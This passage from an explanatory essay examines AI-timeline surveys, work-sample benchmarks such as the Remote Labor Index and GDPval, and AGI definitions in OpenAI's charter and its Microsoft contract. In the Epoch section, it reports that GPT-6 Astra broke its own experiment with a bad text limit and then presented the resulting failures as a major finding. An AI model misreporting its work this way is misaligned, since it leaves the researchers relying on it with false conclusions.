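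According to Portfolio, Grace's team think the fourth wave probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Those researchers may have seen systems that nobody outside those companies had seen. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

No respondent sees every question. According to AI Impacts, some participants are asked about HLMI and others about FAOL. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The survey also assigns the question format randomly. Half of the respondents give a year for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half give a probability for each of a set of future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

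Each respondent therefore supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace's team fit a gamma distribution, from a flexible family of curves often used for waiting times, to each person's three points, then average the curves year by year. The published date is the year when the average probability reaches 50%.

This method gives a minority of very doubtful respondents a lot of influence. Suppose everyone thinks HLMI has a constant 2.8% chance of arriving each year. Each person's curve, and therefore the average, reaches 50% after 24 years. If 40% of them instead thought it would never arrive and the rest kept their forecasts, the average would reach 50% only after 62 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls. The fitting matters especially for distant dates.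 If the furthest year on someone's list in 2023 was 2073, their estimate for 2116 comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve.

The two formats should give the same result, since respondents give points on the same curve in both. But in 2023, people who filled in years gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, while those who filled in probabilities gave it an even chance within 34. Grace's team don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

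### The dates

| Wave | HLMI, 50% date | Years away | FAOL, 50% date | Years away | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 56 |

Two of these dates differ between sources. Grace's team first reported the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, then changed it slightly after improving their code and data cleaning. The 2138 date is 2016 plus the 122 years given in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, gives 2136 instead.

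The gap in years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is now the smallest it has been, but the ratio has grown. In 2016 FAOL was forecast to be 2.7 times as far away as HLMI, and in 2024 it was forecast to be 4.1 times as far away. Both milestones are now expected sooner, but the expected wait for HLMI has shrunk by a larger proportion.

Forecasts changed most between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The expected wait for each milestone shrank by more than a third. The survey also covers specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and the forecast dates for 32 of these moved earlier by only one year on average. Researchers expected most of them within a decade, so those dates had less room to move. It is harder to explain why the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks with forecasts from 2016 had moved later by 2023, while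 the date for doing every task had moved 14 years earlier.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, unless an occupation includes something that isn't a task. Consistent forecasts should therefore put FAOL no later than HLMI. There are reasons to expect FAOL even sooner, since a machine might be worse than a person at a few parts of a job but better at the job as a whole, and FAOL requires only that someone could build the machines. The respondents instead put FAOL much later than HLMI.

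Each person answered only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, and a gap of more than 50 years has appeared in all four waves, so the difference must come mainly from the questions.

The 2016 wave shows that the problem also arises when respondents are asked about individual occupations. Before answering the FAOL question, the people who got it gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the results by where respondents took their first degree.

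| 50% date, in years from 2016 | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 169 | 104 |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 74 | 30 |

The North American respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every task in 74 years but would need another 50 to do the job of an AI researcher. The Asian respondents put full automation five years before the automation of AI researchers, which is impossible because full automation includes that occupation. That five-year difference could be noise in a small sample, but the much larger gap between HLMI and the automation of AI research is harder to explain that way.

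Grace's team say they don't know why the gap exists. If both questions are about the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that only the wording changed the answer. Sarma and colleagues treat it that way, but they quote Müller and Bostrom's milder definition as though it were Grace's. Under the milder definition, a gap would be reasonable, since machines could match a typical human in most professions long before they beat people in all of them.

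The term "framing effect" also does little to explain why the answers differed. Grace and colleagues list several differences between the questions that could have caused this. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add two misreadings that they thought possible based on their experience testing the questions. The survey's other results make some of these explanations more plausible than others.

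Only the HLMI question asks people to assume that science continues undisturbed, so someone who expects a war or a ban might give FAOL a later date. But the expected disruption would have to be very large to explain the gap between the two forecasts. If we treat the 2023 HLMI forecast as a constant 2.8% chance a year, moving the even-odds date from 24 years to 93 requires a 46% chance that progress stops for good. That would also put the 10% date for FAOL at about 2030, but the actual forecast was 2037.

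People may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. However, truck drivers and surgeons both do physical work, and respondents in 2016 expected machines to replace them many decades before they replaced AI researchers. In 2023, Grace's team asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Skilled manual trades were not in the top five.

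Some respondents may have given the date when employers would use the machines, despite the instruction. Adoption could add decades, as it did for electric motors in factories. But the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Faster technological progress isn't the same as adoption in every workplace, but a typical researcher who expects it within 30 years probably wouldn't add 69 years for adoption.

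Working through examples may explain the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts. People who get the FAOL question have just dated four occupations and named one they expect to be among the last automated. If they have said that machines won't be able to do AI research for a century, they can hardly say that machines will do everything in 30 years. The HLMI group isn't asked about occupations first, and may answer with ordinary tasks in mind rather than the hardest one. This explanation fits the results best, because the gap already appears in the answers about AI research, which come before the question about full automation. It still doesn't explain why AI research seemed so much harder as an occupation than as part of "every task".

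One possibility is that people know their own work in detail. An AI researcher thinking about "every task" may imagine writing code, running experiments and drafting papers. Thinking about the occupation also brings to mind choosing a problem, noticing that a result is too good to be true, and deciding when to give up. These are all tasks, but people rarely list them. A teacher's list might likewise include planning lessons and marking essays but leave out noticing that a pupil has stopped talking to her friends.

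If that is right, respondents used knowledge to answer the occupation question that they didn't use for the task question, and the later date deserves some weight. But knowing an occupation well can also make people overestimate how hard it is to automate, and AI researchers had more reason than most to think their own work was special.

Grace could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Half of the FAOL group could get the assumption about science, and half could answer the FAOL question before the questions about the four occupations. If asking about FAOL first moved its date close to HLMI's, the occupations would explain the gap.

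The gap is a reason for caution about other estimates that go from tasks to occupations. Automation looked less extensive when the OECD study broke Frey and Osborne's occupations into tasks, but asking about tasks in Grace's surveys makes it look much closer. The two cases involve different questions, but they don't suggest a simple correction, such as adding 20 years to any forecast about tasks. People, including AI researchers, seem to lack a reliable way to judge how far a machine that does many parts of a job is from doing all of it.

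Other evidence fits the HLMI date better than the FAOL date, but it may not settle which to trust. Grace's team also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Other published forecasts are also mostly closer to HLMI. But the rate-of-progress question, like the HLMI question, lets people answer without picturing a whole occupation, so it may share the same weakness.

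Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the predictions are inconsistent across framings and vary so widely that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average. She thinks they are still worth having, because policymakers have to act on some view of the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official. The surveys are good evidence that AI researchers regard full automation as a real possibility within decades and that their expected dates have moved closer, but poor evidence for 2042 or 2098 as dates to plan around.

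### Other respondents and other definitions

The forecast date can depend much less on who is asked than on how the question is worded. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked other groups a question almost identical to HLMI. The median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 for the machine-learning researchers in Grace's first wave. These dates span eight years, while rewording the question in Grace's survey changed the answer by 77 years.

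The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a panel that includes computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of the experts' views on AI's abilities, adoption and effects, alongside the public's views. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

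That definition is about occupations, as FAOL is, but the date is close to the one for HLMI. The definition leaves out physical work, which could explain some of the difference from 2098. But the institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. A 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption is roughly a 40% chance without it, so the date for a 50% chance without the assumption would be later than 2050. The institute also asked whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and experts who disagree about the definition may take years to agree on that.

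Questions about what a panel will say are easy to misread. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. The two are different because someone can be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it has. The institute corrected the report after a critic pointed out the mistake, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel.

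The panel predicted much less adoption than its forecasts of capability might suggest. According to Portfolio, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. Even minor help counts as assistance, such as a chatbot checking a worker's email.

Researchers give much earlier dates when AGI is defined more loosely. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but the result is compatible with Grace's because "a wide range" of tasks is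 much less than "every" task, and the definition leaves out cost and physical work.

Some forecasters now expect AI research, the occupation that Grace's respondents placed so late in 2016, to be automated first. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. The prediction depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and on the forecasters' own model, which they warn may contain errors. They are a small group who follow AI closely, and their view can't represent that of thousands of researchers. But if they are even roughly right, AI research was a bad choice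 for the last occupation to become automatable, which made the FAOL dates based on it too late.

In Anthropic's October 2026 survey about people's own work, 5% of US workers expected AI to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff. Both groups could be right, because much of the work at an AI company is programming and research on a computer, while the American workforce also includes roofers and nurses. Anthropic's staff also know more about upcoming AI, but they have chosen to work for a company whose success depends on it. It would be fairer to compare Anthropic's programmers with programmers elsewhere, who do similar work but have less contact with new models.

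This question avoids some of the problems with HLMI and FAOL, because people know their own jobs and 2030 is close enough for them to find out whether they were right. But a programmer who hands over four-fifths of today's tasks to AI may still work full-time, spending the freed time on the remaining fifth or on new work that nobody had time for before.

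## Tests on samples of paid work

Work-sample tests give an AI real or realistic paid assignments and compare its output with a professional's, whereas people who answer surveys have to imagine how an AI would do in a job. Nobody has tested machines in every occupation on Nilsson's list, and these tests are the closest substitute. But scores vary widely from test to test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a professional on 71% of comparisons in one test and on 2.5% of projects in another.

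### Whole freelance projects

The 2.5% comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built with the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and dropped those that would be hard to test, which left 43. They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers and collected 550 finished projects from them, paying $41 each on average. After several rounds of checking, and after adding some work they had found elsewhere online, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

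Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, made to go with a recorded voiceover. Another is a dimensioned floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photos and measurements. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The whole set is worth about $144,000.

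An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to return finished work. Three human evaluators then independently compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards.

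The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high anyway if they rejected nearly every project. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree on 94% of them. The evaluators must have done better than random judges, who would hardly ever pass the same project. Still, the figure is weak evidence of how well they agree on borderline work, which becomes more common as AI improves. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

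In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

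| Agent | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Scale Labs |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Scale Labs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Scale Labs |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Scale Labs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
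| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Fable 5's score, first published in mid-2026, was originally 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That score was based on 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could judge the other 22. If Fable 5 had failed all 22, it would have scored 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, both give the corrected score of 15.8%.

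Scale Labs gives no confidence interval. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the 15.8% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. With that margin, the results still show a real improvement since October 2025, but they can't rank GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, which are one project apart.

The 41.3% calls for more caution because it comes from Anthropic's own page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, whose results table doesn't name the judges. The same table gives Fable 5.1 a score of 17.9%, close to what human evaluators gave Fable 5, so Anthropic probably didn't use a much more lenient standard. Still, a score that more than doubles from one version to the next should be checked independently. If the result holds up, AI went from finishing one project in 40 to about two in five within about 13 months.

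### Better models and better conditions

Some of the rise is due to the conditions under which the agents worked. In the first round, each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. For the round that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other agents. Agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor if they needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising until the critic accepted the work or it reached the spending limit.

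An employer would also give a worker the right software and someone to check the work, so these changes make the test a better measure of feasibility. But they make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

The budget also matters for definitions that include cost, such as Grace's milestones. A limit of $150 is not far below the $200 that the median project cost a client. The automation rate ignores what the AI spends, but Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the fall in the cost of the whole set when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable option for each project:

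autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the human costs)

If the AI fails a project, its cost for that project counts as infinite, so the buyer has to use the human. Suppose a human charges $100 for one project and $900 for another, and an AI finishes the first for $10 but fails the second. The automation rate is 50%. The AI has done 10% of the work by value, and the total cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%.

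Counting dollars instead of projects changes the results. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, which is about half its automation rate. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same automation rate, but the projects Sonnet completed were worth $1,280 and Grok's were worth $858.

Cheap projects are not necessarily short, and a project's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken and found that the newer models did no worse on the long ones. METR assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI when it estimates how long a task AI can complete, which may be reasonable for programming. Across many trades, though, current models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving game, while they finish some digital art in minutes that would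 take a person hours. So even if a forecast of when AI will do week-long jobs is right for programmers, it may be wrong for music transcribers.

### Why AI judges are too generous

A human evaluator took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a deliverable passed, so three evaluators need about 137 hours in total to judge one model's 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

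The team tuned the judge on four earlier models, setting its threshold so that it passed about 3% of those models' work, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators had passed. Then they used it on two models that were not used in the tuning.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
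| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

Other reasonable thresholds gave overestimates by a factor of roughly 3 for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 for Opus 4.8. The judge would also have greatly overstated the speed of progress. Its scores made Opus 4.8 about six times as good as the earlier models, while human evaluators found it about two and a half times as good.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging such work takes the same skills as doing it. An evaluator has to open a file in professional software, navigate it and notice what a client would notice. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A person who opens the model sees the problem at once, but an AI that can't use the software reliably may look only at the picture.

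The tuning probably also has a simpler problem. A threshold that separates good work from bad for one generation of models may not work for the next, whose failures look more polished. Anyone using an AI judge would then have to retune it against human evaluators for every new model, which would lose most of the saving from using an AI judge.

The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It could therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a model. Nilsson's fraction, however, requires the share of the work that the better version would do acceptably, and an employer can't get that from the judge.

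### Single tasks from 44 occupations

The 71% for GPT-5.2 comes from GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI named it after gross domestic product because they started from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Within those sectors they chose 44 occupations that consist largely of knowledge work and have high total wages, including lawyers, software developers, financial managers and registered nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, about 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI released 220 of them to the public.

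In a typical task, the AI uses supplied reference files to produce a document, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts from the same occupation then compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. They prefer one or call it a tie, and the AI's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI designed the test and also sells these two later models, although it published a competitor's lead at launch, which counts in its favour.

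OpenAI also offers an automated grader, which agrees with the experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. That is a much smaller problem than the Center for AI Safety had with its AI judge, perhaps because an AI can read a legal brief more easily than it can inspect a 3D model. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a grader can agree with experts most of the time and still give an inflated score if most of its mistakes favour the AI. OpenAI describes its grader as "not a full substitute for industry expert graders".

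GDPval covers occupations much better than the Remote Labor Index does, and its experts don't know whose work they are judging. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable is the professional's, because they use it as the reference, so any prejudice against AI could lower the score. GDPval leaves out most of what surrounds a task in a working day. Writing a care plan is part of nursing, for example, but doing it well doesn't show that an AI would notice a patient in the next bed struggling to breathe.

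### Two-thirds of a rubric

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on five kinds of task that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Each task had a rubric listing what the output should get right, based on the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average.

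This doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the work. Epoch would be happy to hand over a task only at 100%, and Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. The models' success rate would have been close to zero by the standard of the Remote Labor Index.

An AI could average 65% by meeting 65% of the rubric on each of 20 tasks, in which case it has finished none of them. It could also average 65% by meeting the whole rubric on 13 tasks and none of it on the other seven, in which case an employer could already hand over those 13 tasks. The leading models were much closer to the first case.

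The items on a rubric also differ in difficulty. The models could suggest promising research directions, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit that was too low for the models it was testing to finish their work, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities.

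A mistake like that can take more time to fix than the rest of the output saves. Suppose a researcher takes ten hours to run and write up an experiment, and an AI's version scores 65% on the rubric. If the missing 35% is for labels and formatting, she might fix the AI's version in an hour and save nine. If it includes the text limit, she has to find the error, run everything again and rewrite the conclusions, and she may save nothing.

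The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task. If it had stayed in as a sixth category and a model had scored 100% on it, a 65% average would have risen to 71%. Dropping such tasks makes sense for a company that wants to know what AI still can't do, but it hides some progress. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the score can stay at 65% for years while people hand over more of their work.

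Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to automate his own job. AI failed all his tasks, though he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Since then, AI has mastered at least one of Epoch's regular tasks, which suggests that AI may automate a job one task at a time rather than all at once.

### A job learned over several days

None of these tests checks whether an AI can learn a job, although Nilsson wanted machines that could be taught. The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed one that does, the "Turing-AGI Test", in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and programs such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and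 give it feedback as it works. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

The judge can choose any work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. Ng thinks this matters because developers tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and because a fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence. The collection of narrow programs that could pass Nilsson's test would fail Ng's, unless one of the programs happened to cover the work the judge chose. Ng's test includes work with customers, which the Remote Labor Index leaves out.

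Ng's letter doesn't specify how many jobs a judge should test. Success at call-centre work would show only that the AI could learn that job. To be 95% confident that an AI could do at least 95% of remote jobs, a tester would have to pick 59 at random and see the AI pass every one. At a week each, the tests would take more than a year, and skilled humans would have to do the same jobs for comparison. Several copies of the AI could take the tests at the same time, but the judges and human workers would still have to work the same number of hours.

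Ng wants the test partly to reduce what he sees as hype, and he says it would be good if every system failed. He worries that students are avoiding certain fields because they think AGI is about to arrive, and that executives overestimate what AI will do in the next year or two. A hard test with a clear standard could help them, but only if someone repeats it regularly. The best published score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in the 13 months after October 2025, so a student would have learned very little from a year-old failure.

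### Why the scores differ so much

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | Epoch's staff tasks | Ng's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whole freelance project | Single task | Regular staff task | Several days in a job |
| Context | Supplied in the brief and files | Supplied in the prompt and files | Partly for the AI to find | Training and feedback |
| Bar | As good as the professional's work and acceptable to a client | Preferred to the professional's work, or tied | Share of rubric items met | As good as a skilled human |
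| Main kinds of work | Design, 3D, video, audio, data | Office documents | Research, coding, graphics | Any remote job |
| Example of a score | GPT-5.2: 2.5% | GPT-5.2: 71% | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | None |

GPT-5.2's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are useful to compare because they come from the same model. One possible explanation for the gap is that a project contains many tasks, and a client rejects it if any of them goes wrong. If an AI does each task acceptably 71% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will finish a three-task project 36% of the time and a ten-task project 3% of the time. Compounding errors could therefore reduce a score like GDPval's to one like the Remote Labor Index's.

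Models don't do much worse on projects that take people longer, which is evidence against the idea that mistakes simply accumulate. Accumulated mistakes could still explain part of the gap, because a long project doesn't always have more steps than a short one.

The mix of trades probably explains more. Current models are best at text and code, and GDPval consists largely of documents. Many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to operate graphical software and check the result by eye or ear. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture and game development. If someone ran GDPval's blind comparison on ring designs and animated advertisements, models would very likely score lower.

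The same score also means different things on the two tests. Two equally good professionals would each beat the other about half the time on GDPval, so a score of around 50% means the AI is as good as the professional. A score of 50% on the Remote Labor Index would mean that clients could use the AI's work on only half the projects and would have to find a human for the rest.

Context affects all the scores. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving a model more context improved its performance on GDPval. An employee usually has to find that context, by asking a colleague or remembering what the client disliked last time. The Remote Labor Index supplies a full brief but doesn't let the agent ask the client questions, as a freelancer normally could. Epoch's tasks are the most realistic of the three in this respect, and even the best models produced no work on them that Epoch would have accepted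 without revision.

### From test scores to a fraction of jobs

Nilsson's fraction counts occupations that a machine can do, so a tester has to decide what share of the work in an occupation the machine must get right. The tester can't get that share from any of the published scores. Suppose an economy has 100 occupations, each counted once, and 40 of them are done mainly at a computer. A tester samples projects from 20 of those 40, and an AI completes 40% of the projects.

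| What lies behind the 40% | Occupations the AI can do |
|---|---|
| It completes 40% of the projects in each of the 20 tested occupations, and can't do any other occupation | 0 |
| It completes every project in 8 of the tested occupations and none in the other 12, and can't do any other occupation | 8 |
| As above, but it can also do 8 of the 20 untested computer occupations | 16 |
| As above, and with a robot it can also do a quarter of the other 60 occupations | 31 |

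To tell these cases apart, the tester would first need a separate score for each occupation, based on enough assignments to be reliable. GDPval's 30 tasks per occupation are a reasonable start, but an AI that succeeds on 27 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 97%. An employer might accept a paralegal who gets 97% of assignments right but dismiss one who gets 74% right.

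The assignments also have to represent how workers in the occupation spend their time, including time on work that never ends up in a file.

The tester then needs a human standard. It would be unfair to require an AI to pass on every project, because a second freelancer given the same brief wouldn't always match the first. If competent freelancers matched the original work 80% of the time, an AI that did so equally often would be doing the job acceptably in Nilsson's sense. To measure the human rate, the tester would have to pay people to repeat a sample of the projects, and use judges who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work.

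A full test of the work that people do at a computer would be large but affordable. Nilsson's list has more than 1,500 occupations, so 30 assignments for each would come to at least 45,000. At the average of $41 that Mazeika and colleagues paid, that much finished work would cost about $1.8 million. Having three judges spend 11.4 minutes each on every assignment would take about 26,000 hours per model, or roughly 13 years of full-time work for one person. An AI judge would therefore be very useful, but the one tested so far was wrong by a factor of two or more.

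Researchers who can't afford such tests sometimes use ratings of which tasks AI could help with, but these don't show whether AI could do the tasks itself. In its research on labour market impacts, Anthropic discusses ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that mark authorising drug refills as fully exposed to AI because a language model could speed it up. A pharmacist would still have to authorise the refill, even if the model made the paperwork faster.

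Many occupations wouldn't fit into such a test. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, work with clients, teamwork and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Mazeika and colleagues left these out because they are hard to test, and some of the exclusions may make AI look worse than it is. Coding is one of the things current models do best, but the index excludes back-end programming, which is writing the code that a website's visitors don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web platform.

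Client work is probably the easiest kind of excluded work to add. Ng's test already includes telephone calls, and a tester could hire people to play clients who change their minds halfway through a project. Teamwork would take longer to test, because the AI would have to join a real team for weeks and the tester would have to find out whether its colleagues got more or less done.

Testing a machine in a physical job such as roofer's helper would mean putting a robot on real roofs, in different weather and with different crews, and comparing its work with a person's. Testing one as a care assistant would also require patients who agreed to take part and a supervisor ready to step in. Until someone runs such trials, a tester who reports Nilsson's fraction should state how many occupations the machine can do, how many it has failed at, and how many nobody has tested. With the tests available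 so far, the untested group would be by far the largest.

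## Profit as a test in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and in Suleyman's proposal

A profit test doesn't require paying people to judge work samples, because customers judge the work when they decide whether to buy it. Suleyman's money-making test works this way, and a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. METR lists the $100 billion figure and Nadella's 10% growth among definitions that "focus on economic effects rather than capabilities".

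### What the charter leaves open

OpenAI's first definition of AGI, in its 2018 charter, was "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with no mention of profit. This is clear enough for a mission statement, but anyone applying it to a real system would first have to settle several questions.

OpenAI's charter doesn't say how autonomous an AI must be to count as "highly autonomous." Suppose an AI keeps a company's accounts and a person has to approve any payment above $1,000. Most people would call the AI highly autonomous if such payments come up once a month, but it is closer to an assistant if they come up 40 times a day. The charter also doesn't say whether approvals that the law requires should count against the AI.

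"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the median worker, a seasoned professional or the best person in the field, whether in quality, speed or cost. A translation system might be a hundred times faster than a translator though slightly less accurate, which would be acceptable for a hotel website but not for a drug label. People also increasingly work with AI. If the system should be compared with a translator who also uses it, the system alone can outperform her only if she makes its work worse.

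Like Nilsson's fraction, "most economically valuable work" depends on how the work is weighted. It also depends on which economy is meant. About a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture, compared with fewer than 2% in the United States. If each worker counts equally, a system that can only do computer work is therefore closer to doing "most" work in the United States than in the world as a whole.

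These choices affect when a promise in OpenAI's charter would apply. OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The same rival could seem decades away from AGI if the definition includes most physical work, but close enough to trigger the promise now if it doesn't.

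### From a charter to a contract

In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in the company. OpenAI needed the money for computing power, and planned to raise more by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner. The announcement described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. A system might meet this description without being able to run a shop or mend a roof.

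The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, the trial of Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement repeats the charter's definition but changes "systems" to "a system". On a strict reading, a collection of specialised programs could satisfy the charter but not the contract, though a lawyer could argue that a thousand programs behind one interface are a single system.

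Under the early agreements, Microsoft had no rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), a report on Nadella's testimony. This let OpenAI take Microsoft's money and still promise that no investor would own AGI. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about these terms in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, from the technology news site The Information.

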